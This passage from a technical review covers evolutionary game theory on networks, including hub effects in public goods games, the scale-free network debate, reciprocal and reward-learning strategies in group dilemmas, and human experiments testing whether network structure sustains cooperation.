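- The cooperator pays c once and divides a total benefit of b among its neighbours, like a blood donor whose donation goes to several patients.
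- The cooperator pays c once and each neighbour receives the whole of b, as with open-source software.

A player earns more by defecting, whatever b and c are. On regular networks the three goods differ only in scale, so cooperators never win under pairwise comparison and weak selection. Cooperators sometimes win on unequal networks.

If cooperators pay a cost per neighbour, cooperation can win only when the benefit b is larger than the cost c, so everybody gains if all cooperate. If they pay once and divide the benefit among their neighbours, cooperation can win even when it reduces total wealth. In a "rich club", a few central players link to each other and to everyone else, and the others link only to them. With six central players under pairwise comparison, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio approaches 23 for the good with a cost per neighbour as the periphery grows, and zero for the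 other two goods.

On a star network where each cooperator divides b among its neighbours, a cooperating leaf gives all of b to the hub. Once the number of cooperating leaves slightly exceeds c/b, a cooperating hub earns more than anyone else, and the leaves copy it. With 500 players, b = 2 and c = 1, the hub earns 997 under universal cooperation and each of the 499 leaves loses almost 1. The total payoff is higher than under universal defection, but the leaves are worse off, so the game is not an N-person prisoner's dilemma.

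McAvoy and colleagues found the same problem in a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, using the imitation rule. For the good with a divided benefit, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds 2.57. At that ratio, 75 of the scientists would be better off if nobody cooperated, and everybody gains only when the ratio reaches 34. With a cost per neighbour, the ratio must reach 7.21 for selection to favour cooperation, but cooperation then leaves everybody better off.

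Redistribution helps the players who lose out but makes cooperation harder to establish. If cooperators put a share θ of the benefit into a pool that everybody divides equally, the critical ratio is multiplied by 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves break even when θ is about one half, and at that point the critical ratio doubles.

### Are social networks scale-free?

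*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information systems and social life. It fitted a power law to the players with the most neighbours in each data set, tested whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other distributions. Four per cent of the data sets met the strictest definition of scale-free, and 49 per cent met none of the definitions. In 88 per cent, a log-normal distribution, which can also produce a few players with very many neighbours, fitted as well as the power law or better. None of the social networks met either of the two strictest definitions, and half showed no evidence of a power law.

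As Holme (2019) explains in *Rare and everywhere*, critics replied that "scale-free" describes what a growing network approaches as its size goes to infinity, so a chance deviation in a finite sample doesn't refute it. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tested this idea by drawing random subsets of different sizes from each network and checking whether the numbers of neighbours followed the pattern expected of a power law cut short by finite size. Many networks passed. Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed deviations from the power law among players with few neighbours, also concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

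The fitting method can affect whether a network's fitted power-law exponent implies that the variance in the number of neighbours would stay finite if the network were infinitely large. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 lists of neighbour numbers from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9 per cent of the lists, the conclusion depended on how many of the players tied at the cut-off were included in the fit. In 10.6 per cent, two fitting methods gave opposite conclusions.

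This dispute matters less for the hub effect than it may seem to. In a simulated network of 10,000 players, the variance in the number of neighbours is finite, and the mechanism needs only some players with many times more neighbours than others. Holme similarly argues that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than whether it is a power law. Pinheiro and Hartmann's simulations also favoured moderately unequal networks over extremely unequal ones. The greater worry is that many networks may have no large hubs. In Broido and Clauset's tests, an exponential distribution, under which large hubs are very unlikely, fitted better than the power law in 41 per cent of the data sets and worse in 33 per cent. Network data also record contacts, and a person with 500 contacts doesn't necessarily play 500 games.

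### Do well-connected people earn more?

Defenders of totals answer that payoffs add up in real life. Somebody with more customers sells more, and well-connected people are often richer. Luthi and colleagues argue that averaging erases the advantage of people who have managed to establish and maintain many connections, perhaps through better social skills. Wang and Su also call totals the more intuitive choice for real systems, and Masuda used them for a similar reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) showed in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that even under weak selection, a cooperator with more neighbours has a better chance of taking over the population.

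Luthi and colleagues concede, however, that a person with many connections probably meets each of them less often, and that averages roughly capture the cost of maintaining relationships. If everyone has the same number of hours for playing, a hub plays no more games than a leaf, so having more partners doesn't in itself raise its total. Totals are the right measure when each extra partner adds income without taking time from the others.

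The argument for the hub effect also assumes that people copy the successful without considering how much of that success comes from the position of those they copy. In the two-hub example, a defecting leaf that copies a cooperating hub lowers its own payoff from 1.5 to 1, because the hub's high payoff comes from its 21 links and the leaf still has only one.

The defenders' answer therefore shows that hubs can sustain cooperation in a strict dilemma when more relationships bring more income, bad ones cost little, players imitate high earners, and high earners rarely change strategy by accident. Unequal networks do not favour cooperation in general, though, because a small fee per relationship can reverse the result without changing the network or the players' gain from defecting.

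## Players who respond to the group or learn from their own payoffs

In almost every model so far, players always cooperate or always defect until they copy somebody else. People who meet the same group repeatedly can also respond to what the others did. In a repeated two-person game, a player can use *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then doing whatever the partner did in the previous round. A partner who defects loses the benefit of the player's cooperation in the next round, and the response harms nobody else.

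If one member of a group of five defects, the others can respond only by withholding their own contributions. Everyone shares the benefit of a contribution, so this also punishes the other cooperators. If the others keep contributing, the defector keeps earning more than they do. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity is therefore unlikely to evolve in large groups.

### Cooperating as long as enough others do

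A *reciprocator* contributes in the first round and then whenever at least m − 1 of the others contributed in the round before. The group plays the linear public goods game for ten rounds on average, and players who are not reciprocators defect in every round. A player's gain from reciprocating depends on how many of its co-players are reciprocators.

- With fewer than m − 1, cooperation ends after the first round whatever the player does. Reciprocating costs it 1 − r/n once.
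- With exactly m − 1, the player keeps cooperation going. It loses 1 − r/n in the first round but earns rm/n − 1 in each later round, when a defector would earn nothing.
- With more than m − 1, cooperation continues without the player. Reciprocating costs it 1 − r/n in every round.

For five players, r = 3 and m = 3, the gains are −0.4, −0.4, 6.8, −4 and −4. Each round is a strict dilemma, but the repeated game is a threshold game, with a tipping point and a stable mixture above it. The table gives both for random groups. Its last column shows how strongly reciprocators must cluster to spread when rare, measured as the chance that any given co-player of a reciprocator is also a reciprocator.

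| Cooperators needed (m) | Share below which reciprocators die out | Share at which they settle if they start above | Clustering needed to spread from rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | They always die out | – | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.16 |

Only the strictest rule, m = n, keeps defectors out altogether. Under a more tolerant rule, a lone defector in a group of reciprocators earns 2.4 per round, while each player in a group without defectors earns 2. Defectors therefore spread until many groups have too few reciprocators to keep cooperating.

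Under the strictest rule, one defection ends cooperation for good, so a defector profits only once. Reciprocators resist it if the chance of another round is above

(n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

With r = 1.5, this chance is 0.33 in pairs, 0.56 in groups of four and 0.65 in groups of twenty, and it never exceeds 1/r. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) also finds that larger groups need longer games, for a wider family of strategies and groups of up to twenty. In large enough groups, only the rule that requires everybody else's cooperation is likely to remain stable.

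Full cooperation under the strictest rule is therefore fairly easy to defend, but in large groups it is very hard to reach. With r = 3 and ten rounds, reciprocators take over random groups of five if their starting share is above 39 per cent. The required share rises to 70 per cent in groups of ten, 85 per cent in groups of twenty and 94 per cent in groups of fifty, because every member has to be a reciprocator for cooperation to continue. Tolerance doesn't solve this, since reciprocators in groups of twenty who accept a bare majority of eleven cooperators die out from any starting share.

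Mistakes make the strictest rule worse still. If each player defects by accident one time in a hundred, a group of five gets through a round without a mistake 95 per cent of the time, and a group of fifty only about 60 per cent. On a network, defection can also spread between groups. If players host groups and use one action in all of them, a reciprocator who sees a defection in one group stops contributing in its other groups too, and their members respond in turn.

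These calculations allow only two strategies. Players who always cooperate do as well as reciprocators when there are no defectors, so they can increase by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, included all three types and found that they can coexist in small groups.

### Getting started

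Tolerant reciprocators need the least clustering (last column of the table), because they keep cooperating with only two or three of them in a group. The strictest rule needs 0.16, barely less than the 0.17 that players who always cooperate would need. In groups of twenty, the strictest rule needs 0.30, and reciprocators who need seven cooperators, the smallest number who profit from cooperating, need 0.21. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) derives a general formula for the relatedness that such strategies need. Tolerant rules can invade when group members are only modestly related, but rules that require nearly everyone to cooperate need high relatedness.

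The table's figures are based on the assumptions that co-players are reciprocators independently of one another and that relatives don't compete with each other. Neither assumption holds exactly on a network, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much assortment a network would have to create.

### Gentler responses

Boyd and Richerson's reciprocators either contribute fully or stop. Takezawa argues in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* that their conclusion was premature, because the result changes considerably if players adjust their contributions to the others' average contribution. A single mistake then lowers the contributions of a group of fifty by only 2 per cent in the long run.

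But the gradual rule also punishes more gently. When one member never contributes, the others reduce their contributions by a quarter per round in a group of five and by only 2 per cent in a group of fifty. With r = 3, the rule resists a defector only if games last on average about two rounds in groups of five, four in groups of ten and 24 in groups of fifty. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* finds that the success of this rule and related ones depends critically on group size. In small groups they do about as well as in the two-person game.

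*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies a different solution, in which players cooperate after any round where everyone cooperated or everyone defected. After a mistake, the group defects once and then returns to full cooperation. A permanent defector can exploit the group every second round, so in a long game the group withstands defectors only if r > 2n/(n + 1). This threshold is 1.67 in groups of five and stays below 2 for any group size. Players with a longer memory can defect for several rounds before cooperating again. If they defect for three rounds, an r of 4/3 is enough in a group of any size.

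The calculation agrees with *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), which shows that robust cooperative strategies exist even in very large groups if players punish defection strongly enough and the population is much larger than the group. The prospects for cooperation are poor if the group is nearly as large as the population.

All-or-none behaviour also tends to evolve on its own. In the simulations of *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), players came to cooperate after rounds in which most members cooperated or most defected, and to defect after rounds with an intermediate number of cooperators. Larger groups promoted cooperation when r was small, contrary to the usual finding that they reduce it, but not when r was large.

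Players can also respond to reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), players meet in groups of three and judge each other as good or bad by what they did to others. Under all the stable cooperative norms, players help if both of the others are good and refuse if one is bad. When defectors are rare, groups with two bad members hardly ever occur, so what a norm prescribes for them makes no difference. Refusing still hurts the good member of the group, just as it does without reputations. Cooperation can resist defectors only if contributions are productive enough, and the required productivity depends on the norm.

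### Evolving strategies on grids and networks

Computer scientists have used programs to evolve strategies instead of choosing a few by hand. In *An experimental study of n-person iterated prisoner's dilemma games*, Yao and Darwen (1995) varied group size and found that cooperation was less likely to emerge in larger groups. Their strategies recorded how many of the other players cooperated in each round. Earlier programs had recorded which players cooperated, information that doesn't affect the payoffs and takes up far more memory as groups grow.

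Seo, Cho and Yao (2000), in *The Impact of Payoff Function and Local Interaction*, evolved strategies under several payoff functions and neighbourhood sizes. Groups of cooperators grew larger when the cooperators' payoff line rose more steeply than the defectors', and when Schelling's smallest coalition had fewer members. Smaller neighbourhoods also produced more cooperation.

All three results fit the reciprocator calculation. If the cooperators' line is steeper, the loss from contributing shrinks as more of the others contribute, so members of an established group have less to gain by defecting. When a few cooperators are enough to make a profit, tolerant reciprocators can keep cooperating with several defectors in the group. In a smaller neighbourhood, fewer people could end cooperation by defecting.

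Chiong and Kirley (2011), in *Iterated N-Player Games on Small-World Networks*, placed 900 players on networks that ranged from a grid through small worlds to random regular networks, depending on how many of the grid's links they moved. Each player played 25 rounds with a fixed group of neighbours, in groups of three to nine members. Strategies were based on the last three rounds. After each generation, the better half of the strategies passed on unchanged, while the others could combine with successful neighbouring strategies or mutate. Each run lasted 500 generations, and they repeated every setting 100 times.

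With groups of five, the outcome depended on c/b, the cost of cooperating relative to the benefit:

| c/b | Effect of moving links, compared with the grid |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Less cooperation on every altered network |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | Less cooperation if 30 per cent or more of the links moved |
| 0.5 | No significant difference |
| 0.6 to 1 | More cooperation if 10 per cent of the links moved, otherwise no difference |

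Chiong and Kirley suggest that when cooperation is difficult, a few long-distance links let isolated clusters of cooperators join others. When they moved all of a player's links at once, cooperation fell to a very low level.

The grid did best mostly at costs too low to make the game a dilemma. In the payoff function used, each cooperator adds b to every group member's payoff, including its own, and loses (n − 1)c, so switching to cooperation changes a player's payoff by b − (n − 1)c. In groups of five, defection is therefore the better choice in a single round only if c/b is above 0.25. The limit is 0.5 in groups of three and 0.125 in groups of nine, so comparing group sizes at the same c/b compares games of different difficulty. Moving a few links did help at costs high enough to make the game a dilemma, but few players cooperated at those costs on any network, so the improvement was small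 in absolute terms.

In the snowdrift version, where cooperators share the cost, cooperation was higher throughout and moving links nearly always reduced it. *Effects of Iterated Interactions in Multiplayer Spatial Evolutionary Games* later reported that repetition increases cooperation over a wide range of settings, but that group size and the cost of cooperating still matter.

These simulations allow far more strategies than the theory does, but each run can test only a tiny fraction of them. In a group of four, there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible strategies with a memory of three rounds, and one run can test at most 450,000. The strategies that evolve may therefore depend on which ones a run happens to include.

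### Players who repeat what was rewarded

Reciprocators respond to what others do. Miklos Szilagyi, an engineer at the University of Arizona, also simulated players who respond only to their own payoffs. He calls them Pavlovian in *N-Person Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Szilagyi, 2003). Each player has its own probability of cooperating. A positive payoff makes it more likely to repeat its last action and a negative payoff makes it less likely, by an amount proportional to the payoff.

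In the main example, x is the share of cooperators among the players one interacts with, and the payoffs are

C(x) = 2x − 1 and D(x) = 2x − 0.5.

A defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator at every x, but everybody earns 1 if all cooperate and −0.5 if all defect. The game is a strict dilemma. Suppose 10,000 players all interact with each other. A cooperator's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to C(x), and a defector's in proportion to −D(x). The share of cooperators therefore stays constant on average when

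x·C(x) = (1 − x)·D(x).

With these payoffs the condition becomes 4x² − 3.5x + 0.5 = 0, which has the solutions 0.18 and 0.695.

When 18 per cent of players cooperate, a cooperator earns −0.64 and a defector −0.14, and both become less likely to repeat their choice. The effect is much stronger for cooperators, but there are more than four times as many defectors, so as many players move towards cooperation as away from it. This balance is stable. With fewer cooperators, defectors earn even less and more of them try cooperating. With somewhat more cooperators, defectors have less reason to change.

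When 69.5 per cent of players cooperate, cooperators and defectors both earn positive payoffs and become surer of their choice. Szilagyi found that in populations starting below this share, cooperation fell to about 18 per cent and then fluctuated around that level. Populations starting above it settled at a level that depended on their starting share, with most players certain to cooperate and a few certain to defect.

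Cooperation survives here because these players never compare their payoff with anyone else's or with what they could have earned by choosing differently. A defector who earns −0.14 would earn even less by cooperating, but its negative payoff still leads it to try cooperating sometimes. The average payoff is −0.23, which is better than the −0.5 of universal defection but far below the 1 of universal cooperation.

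The outcome also depends on which payoff counts as zero. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff does not change the dilemma, but it raises the stable share of cooperators from 18 to 41 per cent, because defectors are much more dissatisfied. Adding 1 instead makes every payoff positive, and the stable mixture disappears. Players then mostly keep doing whatever they happened to do early on, and cooperation rises above a tipping point near 59 per cent and falls below it. Adding a constant affects reward-learners on every network, but it affects players who copy others only on networks where players have different numbers of neighbours. For reward-learners, a payoff of zero therefore has to correspond to something real, such as the income that people regard as acceptable.

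### Straight and curved payoffs

*Agent-Based Simulation of Contribution Games* (Szilagyi, 2015) repeated the simulations with five pairs of payoff functions. The table shows where reward-learners settle when everybody interacts with everybody, and when each player interacts only with the eight players around it on a grid. The grid outcomes are for starting shares of up to about 45 per cent. The last column is for players on the same grid who copy the neighbour with the highest payoff.

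| Payoffs | Reward-learners, no network: stable share | Tipping point | Reward-learners, eight neighbours | Copy the best, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2x − 1, D = 2x − 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.70 | Rises gradually with the starting share | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| C = 2x − 1, D = 2.5x − 1 (defectors' line steeper) | 0.33 | 0.67 | about 0.60 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| C = 2x − 1, D = 1.5x − 0.5 (cooperators' line steeper) | 0.23 | 0.63 | about 0.32 | 0.98 to 1 |
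| C = −2x² + 4x − 1, D = C + 0.5 (discounting) | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.19 to 0.26 | Swings around 0.4 from most starts |
| C = 2x² − 1, D = C + 0.5 (synergy) | 0.29 | 0.78 | about 0.32 | above 0.9 |

A player loses nothing by cooperating among defectors in the second game or among cooperators in the third, so both games are borderline cases of the strict dilemma. The other three are strict dilemmas throughout.

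Among reward-learners without a network, a steeper cooperators' line gives 23 per cent cooperators and a steeper defectors' line gives 33 per cent, which differs from what Seo and colleagues found. These players respond to the level of their payoffs. With the steeper defectors' line, a defector among defectors loses 1 instead of 0.5, so more defectors try cooperating. Synergy likewise leads to more cooperation than discounting, because defectors stay dissatisfied for longer when early contributions are worth little.

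Whom a player meets affects reward-learners less than it affects players who copy others. A reward-learner has no competitors who could gain from its contributions, and its strategy doesn't spread to its neighbours. Cooperation persists among reward-learners even without a network, whereas players who copy the best-paid person all defect after the first round in that setting.

The neighbourhood still has some influence because it determines a player's payoff. In small neighbourhoods, some players have many cooperating neighbours by chance, earn positive payoffs and become committed cooperators. This probably explains why the grid has more cooperators than the population without a network. Szilagyi also started with one half of the grid defecting and the other cooperating. When players interacted only with their immediate neighbours, cooperation gradually spread into the defecting half. When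 they interacted with everyone up to ten places away, a strip without cooperators formed between the two halves.

The formula for the stable share can also be wrong. In the discounting game, it predicts 11 per cent cooperators, but a population without a network that started at 60 per cent settled at 43. One likely reason is that both types earn positive payoffs at the start, so many players become certain of their choice before the share can fall. A player who is certain to cooperate and keeps earning a positive payoff never changes. Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky (2013) showed that no formula for the equilibrium is available once probabilities have to stay between zero and one, so they used simulations. They also let cooperators and defectors learn at different speeds. If cooperators react twice as strongly to their payoffs as defectors do, the stable share in the main example falls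 from 18 to 14 per cent.

### The same grid with players who copy the best

In most of the games in the table, players who copied their best-paid neighbour cooperated far more than reward-learners. Oddly, the copiers usually ended up cooperating more when fewer of them cooperated at the start. In the main example, starting with 10 per cent cooperators led to 96 per cent, while starting with 90 per cent led to 83 per cent.

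Other dilemmas don't produce such high figures. Szilagyi (2015), in *Emergent Behavior of "Rational" Agents in Some Forgotten N-Person Games*, used the same rule and the same kind of grid for 27 games with straight payoff lines in which defectors earn at least as much as cooperators at every x. All 27 ended in total defection. Payoffs at either end of a line could be only −1, 0 or 1, so wherever defectors have an advantage at one end, it is at least 1, which is twice the advantage in the main example. A large gap makes it harder for clusters to protect cooperators.

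However, the reported total defection can't be exact in every case. If C = 2x − 1 and D = x, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 1, more than any defector with a defecting neighbour, so a three-by-three block of cooperators should survive under the stated rule. A random start with half cooperators on a grid of 10,000 players contains about 19 such blocks.

Szilagyi ran each of these games at least three times, always starting with half the players cooperating. The repeated runs gave nearly the same results, but runs from a single starting share can't reveal a tipping point. In the 2003 simulations, when players judged their choices by their average past payoff, clusters of cooperators formed and then shrank from the edges, and defection took over only after several thousand rounds. If the simulation had stopped after a few hundred rounds, the network would have appeared to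 sustain cooperation.

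## What people do when they play on networks

Most models in which a network sustains cooperation assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. People might instead respond to whether their neighbours cooperate, or look only at their own earnings. To find out, experimenters place participants on a virtual network, pay them according to the game, and compare people who keep the same neighbours with people who get new ones every round. Reshuffling doesn't change how many games each person plays, but it breaks up clusters of cooperators, so if the models are right, cooperation should be higher with fixed neighbours.

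### Experiments in which the network made no difference

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, recreated Nowak and May's grid with 169 students in Madrid, placed on a virtual 13-by-13 grid. Each student chose one action for all eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0, the same borderline dilemma as in the original simulations. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

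The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. More than half cooperated at the start, but the share fell for about 25 rounds and settled close to that of the reshuffled rounds, which stayed at about 20 per cent. When neighbours became fixed again, 32 per cent cooperated at first, but the share soon fell back. In simulations with the same grid and payoffs, players who copied their best-paid neighbour ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, depending on how they started.

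The same students played all three parts, so they had already seen cooperation collapse before the reshuffled part. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed an experiment without this drawback, which Arne Traulsen and others had run with 400 people. Each group of 16 played on a four-by-four grid, where everyone had four neighbours. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten got new ones every round. Cooperation declined in both, with no significant difference between them, and median earnings were 15.40 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.00 euros with changing ones.

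The largest experiment, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), tested whether hubs affect cooperation. The participants were 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Payoffs were in the same proportions as on the Madrid grid. Over 51 rounds, cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks, falling quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent. Well-connected players cooperated about as often as others, although there were too few hubs to measure this precisely. In 59 further rounds with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

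This experiment was a weaker test of hubs than of lattices. The screen showed neighbours' earnings per link, so that nobody could work out how many neighbours another player had. The hub effect depends on players comparing total earnings, and at the temptation used here (10/7, or 1.43) it almost vanishes in simulations where they compare averages instead. Even participants who wanted to copy successful neighbours would therefore have had little reason to copy a hub. On the lattice everyone had four links, so comparing earnings per link was equivalent to comparing totals.

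*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) tested overlapping groups. In each game, 24 people recruited online received 10 points in each of ten rounds and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each contribution and split it equally between the contributor and their five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, to a random regular network, where only 9 per cent of pairs of neighbours are linked. The networks all look alike to a player, so any difference in behaviour has to come from how the neighbours are connected.

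Contributions declined similarly on all five networks over 23 games, and the differences were not significant in any round. Alessandra Cassar had reported that network shape mattered in an earlier experiment with 18 players per network. Suri and Watts point out that Cassar's networks differed about as much in the first twenty rounds as at the end, so most of the gap came from how people happened to start.

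In another 30 games, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. Nearly every person had exactly one planted player as a neighbour. People next to a planted cooperator gave more than in ordinary games, and people next to a planted defector gave less. Triangles didn't strengthen these effects. Two linked people who shared a planted neighbour gave more similar amounts, higher near a cooperator and lower near a defector, so clustering didn't make people more generous overall.

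Suri and Watts then placed four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs. People with two planted cooperators as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding tempting. The increase did not spread beyond direct neighbours, and people two steps away gave slightly less than they would have in a game without planted players.

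### An experiment in which fixed neighbours helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used payoffs too low for a network to help cooperation. Under the rule for death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is favoured only if b/c, the benefit to each neighbour divided by the cost per neighbour, is greater than the number of neighbours k. They placed players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three on either side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points, as in the game the rule was derived for, so every version was a strict dilemma. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings.

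In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6, in sessions of about eight. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and fell when the program reshuffled them each round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, in sessions of about 24 people. The players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds. Rand and colleagues tested nine versions, combining two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation levelled off in the three versions with b/c above k and kept falling in the other six. In the final round, cooperation was no higher when b/c equalled k than when it was below k. Reshuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline even when b/c was above k.

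Clusters formed only when b/c was greater than k. Cooperators then had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, which is the assortment the theory describes, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

### Comparing the payoffs

Whether these findings conflict depends first on whether the other experiments met the condition. Some of their payoff tables can't be split into a cost and a benefit. For these, Rand and colleagues use an equivalent ratio,

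(R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

which again has to be greater than k. For payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0, it equals 17/3, or 5.67.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Players saw neighbours' earnings | Did cooperation hold on the fixed network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid grid | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | Yes | No |
| Traulsen's 400 players | 16 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
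| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | Per link | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, network with hubs | 604 | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Per link | No |
| Rand and colleagues, students | about 8 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online, b/c above k | about 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online, all other versions | about 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Yes | No |

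The rule predicts three of the five null results. The condition is even stricter in small populations. By the exact formula for finite networks, b/c must exceed 7 on a grid of 16 players with four neighbours each, which is more than twice the ratio in Traulsen's experiment. In the online games with four neighbours and 24 players, the threshold is 5.5, just below the ratio of 6 at which cooperation held.

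Models make different predictions for the Madrid grid. With eight neighbours, the rule for weak selection predicts that cooperation fails. Nowak and May's copy-the-best rule predicts that cooperators hold most of the grid, because the temptation of 1.43 is below 8/5. The null result therefore counts against copy-the-best, but not against every model in which people imitate success.

The two Spanish school networks do conflict with the rule. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. The single run matters little here, because cooperation halved in a network of 625 people where, by the rule, it should have done well. The second objection is stronger, because players who switch strategy at random break up clusters, which raises the required ratio. In the three successful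 online versions, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that switching at this rate raises the required ratio for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. The Spanish ratio was 5.67, so somewhat more frequent switching among the students would have raised the required ratio above it.

Rand and colleagues make the same argument about an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel, which found no stable cooperation even though it met the condition, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. Participants didn't know the payoff rules and had to work them out from the results, which probably led to a lot of trial and error.

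Even where the rule's predictions were right, people may not have been imitating anyone. Reshuffling breaks up clusters, but it also removes the chance to repay a neighbour, and repayment is easier with few neighbours and a large benefit. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in the other experiments even with fixed neighbours. But most of those experiments had more neighbours or smaller benefits, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. They also suggest that people may cooperate as long as they don't lose by it, which takes only one cooperating neighbour when b/c is above k. This can't be the full explanation, because cooperation fell on the Madrid grid and in the Spanish schools, where a cooperator never earned less than zero.

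### Responding to what neighbours do

Grujić and colleagues found that most students on the Madrid grid reacted to how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round and to what they themselves had done. Players who had cooperated were more likely to cooperate again the more neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, their chance of cooperating again was above one half if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected seldom switched to cooperation, and were no more likely to when many neighbours were cooperating. Grujić and colleagues call this *moody conditional cooperation*. In the last part, 91 of the 169 students behaved this way, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. All three types earned about the same, so nobody had much to gain by copying another type.

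The high-school students followed the same pattern on both networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that differences in earnings didn't predict what a student would do next.

Tests for imitation gave less uniform results. On the Madrid grid, more than 70 per cent of choices matched that of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood. But with only two actions some matches would occur by chance, and the rate was about the same after the researchers shuffled the students' positions in the data. In Traulsen's experiment, about 75 per cent of choices matched, slightly but significantly more than after shuffling. Players there were also more likely to switch when the best-paid neighbour playing the opposite action was further ahead of them, so earnings may have had some influence. However, the same players often switched even when all four neighbours were playing the same action as they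 were. Grujić and colleagues found in simulations that this random switching was enough to cancel any benefit of the network, even in much larger populations. Without it, the copy-the-best rule gave very different results for fixed and reshuffled neighbours.

A network doesn't change the overall level of cooperation if people respond only to how many of their neighbours cooperate. Suppose every player cooperates with a probability of 10 per cent plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. If everybody cooperates 20 per cent of the time, on average 20 per cent of anyone's neighbours cooperate, and the rule gives 10 + 10 = 20 per cent again. This rate is the same on a lattice, on a network with hubs and in a population where neighbours change every round. Cooperators may cluster, but each extra cooperating neighbour adds the same amount to a player's probability, so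 clustering doesn't raise the overall rate.

Moody players are more complicated because their response to a cooperating neighbour depends on their own last move. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody players, using the behaviour measured on the Madrid grid. Cooperation was neither higher nor lower on networks than in a well-mixed population. The simulation correctly predicted the result of the later experiment in the Spanish schools.

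It is less clear why people behave this way. On the Madrid grid, moody cooperation appeared only with fixed neighbours, which suggests students were repaying the people who had treated them well. In Traulsen's experiment, people with changing neighbours reacted the same way as people with fixed ones, although the neighbours they were reacting to had already gone. The Madrid students met changing neighbours only after 47 rounds with fixed ones, so they may have learned that repaying strangers is pointless.

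### Update rules that ignore neighbours' earnings

In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked whether the same result holds for any rule in which players ignore what others earn. They simulated 1,000 players with an average of ten neighbours on a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network and a random network that changed every round. They also used two real networks, one of e-mail contacts at a Spanish university and one of users of an encryption program. Each player started with a random probability of cooperating and, under most rules, updated it every ten rounds. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0.

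| Update rule | Uses neighbours' earnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (two versions), death-birth with the player included, copy the best | Yes | Depends on the network |
| Copy a random neighbour | No | Stays near one half on average on every network |
| Move towards the action that would have paid more against the neighbours' last choices | No | Full defection on every network if S is below 0 |
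| Repeat actions that paid more than the player aspired to | No | Settles at 30 to 40 per cent on every network |

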